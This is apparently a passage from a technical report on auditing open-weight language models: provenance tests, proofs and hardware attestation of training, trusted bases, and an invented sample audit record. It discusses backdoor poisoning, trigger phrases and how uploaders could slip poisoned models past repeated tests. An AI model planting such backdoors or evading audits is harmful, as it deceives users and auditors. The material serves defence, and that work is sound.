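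The largest models in the study had 70 billion parameters. One of them, Miqu-70B, is a documented case of a model with an undisclosed base. It came from the French company Mistral but reached the public through a leak. The test found that its weights were related to those of Meta's Llama 2-70B, again with a probability too small for the computer to represent. Two other 70-billion-parameter models showed no such relation (probabilities of 0.57 and 0.54). The test shows a shared origin but not which model came first, so an auditor also needs release dates or a method such as *Witness Overlap*.

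If a product's weights are private, the auditor can examine only its model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives this suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. The test then compares that count with how often the suspect agrees with unrelated control models. Suppose the suspect agrees with the claimed parent on 480 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 400. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would occur about once in 6,000 tries.

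On more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80% to 90% of the real parent relationships, and 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct. That is good enough to open an investigation, but a hub shouldn't remove a model on this evidence alone, because 5% to 10% of the parents it names are wrong. The team did not test it against uploaders trying to evade it. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of likely ancestors instead of one, which suits merged models better.

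A recall that relies on weight comparison could miss a model that picked up harmful behaviour by training on another model's answers. Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent if it started from its own random weights.

An auditor who knows the base model can check some claims easily. If the uploader says they merged a rank-16 adapter into the weights, subtracting the base weights should leave a difference of rank at most 16 in each changed matrix, apart from rounding noise. A higher rank than that would mean the uploader's account is incomplete.

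### Proving how a model was trained

Parentage shows only which model the publisher started from. To confirm how the publisher then trained it, an auditor could repeat the training with the publisher's data and settings, which would take little compute for a small fine-tune. The result may not match exactly, because hardware can round differently from run to run, so the auditor would compare behaviour as well as weights. Many publishers will refuse to hand over the data needed for retraining.

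A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting a publisher prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing the private information that went into it. The difficulty is the time needed to prove every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) cites a published figure for an earlier system, Kaizen, which takes 882 seconds to prove a single step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days, and Qwen2.5-7B has roughly 700 times as many parameters as that image model.

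Proving only the changes in a LoRA adapter is much faster. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each step at rank 8 took about 17 seconds to prove, or roughly two days for 10,000 steps. A laptop could check the final 4.1-megabyte proof in 0.18 seconds. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs of LoRA fine-tuning for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Proofs for hobbyists' adapters are therefore becoming possible, though proving is still slower than the training itself.

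The method that Liang and colleagues propose is faster because it proves only a model's test score, not its training history. The publisher first commits to a set of weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the publisher proves what the model scored on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof would take about 131 seconds, an estimate that sums benchmarks of separate operations. Committing to the weights would take about another half an hour, but only once. An auditor doesn't need this proof for an open-weight model, since they can run the questions themselves.

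Secure hardware is another way to confirm a training run. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and sign a statement of what they loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that this statement covers the software present at launch. For the statement to cover training, the system must also record the data and the resulting model.

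*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) does this on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. The system hashes each training example as the program reads it, and the combined hash is the same whatever order the examples are read in. Attestation adds less than 11% overhead to common operations on the same secure hardware, which makes it far more practical than a zero-knowledge proof.

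Secure hardware's guarantees exclude physical attacks, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that designers have increasingly traded resistance to such attacks for speed. An uploader who trains at home has physical access to the machine, so their attestation is less convincing than one from a rented cloud server, where they can't touch the hardware.

When a model doesn't fit into secure hardware, spot checks can replace full attestation. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a cloud provider records hashes at intervals during fine-tuning. The customer later picks random blocks of the training, and secure hardware recomputes them. If the provider tampered with 1% of the blocks, checking 100 would reveal it 63% of the time, and checking 300 would reveal it 95% of the time.

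| Method | What it can show | Largest model tested | Error rate or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison by Zhu and colleagues | Whether two models share an origin | 70 billion parameters | All 69 related pairs found among 21 models |
| Output comparison by Nikolić and colleagues | Whether one model probably descends from another | 4 billion | 5% to 10% of accusations wrong, 10% to 20% of relationships missed |
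| Kaizen, as reported by Liang and colleagues | That each training step was correct | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | A committed model's score on chosen questions | 13 billion | 131 seconds, plus about half an hour once |

None of these methods shows that the training data were harmless. Someone who trains honestly on poisoned data can produce a valid proof or attestation of that training. Jin and colleagues worry about a dishonest cloud provider and assume that the customer supplied the data, whereas a malicious uploader chooses both the data and the training. An auditor still has to inspect the data or test the model's behaviour.

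### Which base models to trust

Comparing a fine-tune with its base can't reveal a backdoor that both contain, and a few hundred poisoned documents are too few to find by reading the base model's training data.

A regime's list of trusted base models should therefore include the evidence for trusting each one, usually a hash from the developer and a set of tests with known error rates. Microsoft's scanner is useful here because it doesn't need a second model for comparison.

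Auditors could also fine-tune bases from two unrelated developers on the same data. If only one of the fine-tuned models misbehaves, auditors have reason to examine its base more closely. The weight comparison by Zhu and colleagues can help confirm that the two bases are unrelated. This test would not catch poison that both developers had collected from the same web pages.

Developers could help by giving auditors checkpoints saved during pretraining. If a backdoor appears in one checkpoint but not in an earlier one, auditors can narrow the search for its source to the data used in between. Nobody seems to have tested whether auditors could find a backdoor this way, and the model changes so much between checkpoints that a backdoor may be hard to detect.

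When a base model fails a later test, auditors have to reopen every audit that relied on it. That is practical only if each audit record identifies the base model by its hash.

### The requirements

The table separates what auditors could do now from what still needs research or legal force. As the previous section explains, current law barely applies to people who fine-tune or merge models.

| Requirement | Available now | Needs research | Needs law or a binding contract |
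|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted bases | Tools to hash and sign official files | Tests for poison from pretraining | Access to pretraining data |
| Clean references | Anyone can train them | How many are needed, and how varied | No |
| Lineage records for recall | Formats and weight comparisons | Private parents in merges; models trained on other models' answers | A hub's rules could require them |
| Access to weights and data | Public weights | Cheaper ways to check private data | Access to data the publisher wants to keep private |
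| Withheld tests | Auditors can write and rotate them | How quickly repeated use gives them away | No |
| Published error rates | Figures from small laboratory tests | Trials with realistic models and attackers | A condition of working as an auditor |
| Random re-audits | Possible for any public model | How often to repeat them | Funding |
| Incident reports | Voluntary disclosures | A common format for contaminated weights | A duty to report |
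| Consequences for false claims | A hub can remove a model or an account | Telling lies from honest mistakes | Fines or damages against identifiable publishers |

Clean references are probably the best early purchase. With 30 references for a base, the two-sigma rule would wrongly flag about 3% of similar clean models, compared with 7% with only five. If each cost $100, 30 references for each of 20 popular bases would cost $60,000. The references should be as varied as the models auditors will test.

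Withheld tests work best if the auditor records the model's hash before choosing the questions, so that the uploader can't adapt the model to them. Repeated submissions weaken this protection. If a poisoned model has a 5% chance of passing each time, an uploader who submits 50 variants has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. A limit on attempts would help, though honest uploaders will want an explanation when their models fail, and a detailed explanation reveals part of the test.

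Even unchanged models are worth re-auditing, because newer detectors may find what older ones missed. Choosing some models for re-audit at random would prevent auditors from neglecting those they expect nobody to check again, and any problems found would give a rough idea of how much the original audits missed.

A reporting system for contaminated weights would be nearly empty at first, since there are no confirmed cases from public hubs. It would still be worth having, because the absence of cases may mean either that attacks are rare or that companies do not disclose them, and a duty to report would make the second explanation less likely.

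Penalties for false provenance claims give uploaders a reason to claim nothing. A hub could reduce this incentive by labelling models whose history has not been tested and ranking them lower in search results. Mistakes are common enough that uploaders should get a chance to correct a wrongly named base model before anyone treats the error as a lie.

### Anonymous uploaders, merges and signed poison

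An anonymous uploader can still sign models. The signatures link everything uploaded from one account, so the uploader can build a record, under a pseudonym, of models that passed later tests. But an attacker can do the same before uploading a poisoned model. Auditors should therefore give more weight to evidence that doesn't depend on identity, such as data they can read and training they can repeat.

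Merges are easier to verify than fine-tunes, because there is no training to repeat. If an uploader claims to have mixed 60% of model A with 40% of model B, the auditor can calculate

remainder = merged weights − (0.6 × A + 0.4 × B)

The remainder should be no larger than rounding error. Anything more suggests that the merge used a different recipe or included something extra. This check requires access to every parent, and a parent that the uploader won't release should count as untested. Each parent and the merged model need separate audits, because two models that behave well separately may not do so when combined.

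A signed model can still be poisoned, either because the publisher is malicious or because an honest publisher used contaminated data, so a signature should not make an auditor more lenient. If poisoning is discovered, users can use the signature to identify the exact versions to remove, and the publisher can't plausibly deny having released the file unless someone stole their key or account.

### A sample audit record

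The fine-tune below is invented, as are its results. The record gives separate verdicts on the files, the history and the behaviour.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron-Claims-7B, an assistant for questions about insurance claims |
| Version | One named commit; hashes recorded for all 12 files |
| Signature | Valid for all 12 files, including the chat template; the signer's legal identity is unknown |
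| **Verdict on the files** | **Confirmed as the signer's release** |
| Claimed history | Rank-16 LoRA trained on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 12,000 examples, then merged into the weights |
| Base | Hash matches the official release; no test for triggers that depend on meaning |
| Weight comparison | Related to the claimed base; 16 strong directions in each changed matrix |
| Training data | Supplied privately; 600 random examples read, none harmful |
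| Retraining | Not done |
| **Verdict on the history** | **Consistent with the claim, but not proved** |
| Ordinary prompts | No harmful answers to 3,000 prompts, so the rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.1% |
| Detectors | Scores below thresholds set with 30 clean references |
| Trigger search | Nothing found; the same search found 26 of 30 planted backdoors with fixed phrases |
| **Verdict on the behaviour** | **Cleared for fixed-phrase triggers that unlock harmful answers, with a measured miss rate of 13% (possibly as high as 31%)** |
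| Not covered | Quantised copies, use with tools, and triggers based on dates or meaning |
| Gate decision | Allow for chat; quarantine for any system with access to payments or customer files |
| Next audit | In six months, after a random selection, or immediately if the base fails a test |

The data check is the weakest entry. If 600 examples are checked and none are harmful, up to about 60 harmful ones could remain in the full set of 12,000, and Paxton-Fear reportedly needed only ten to create a backdoor. At 30 seconds each, one person could read all 12,000 in about 100 hours.
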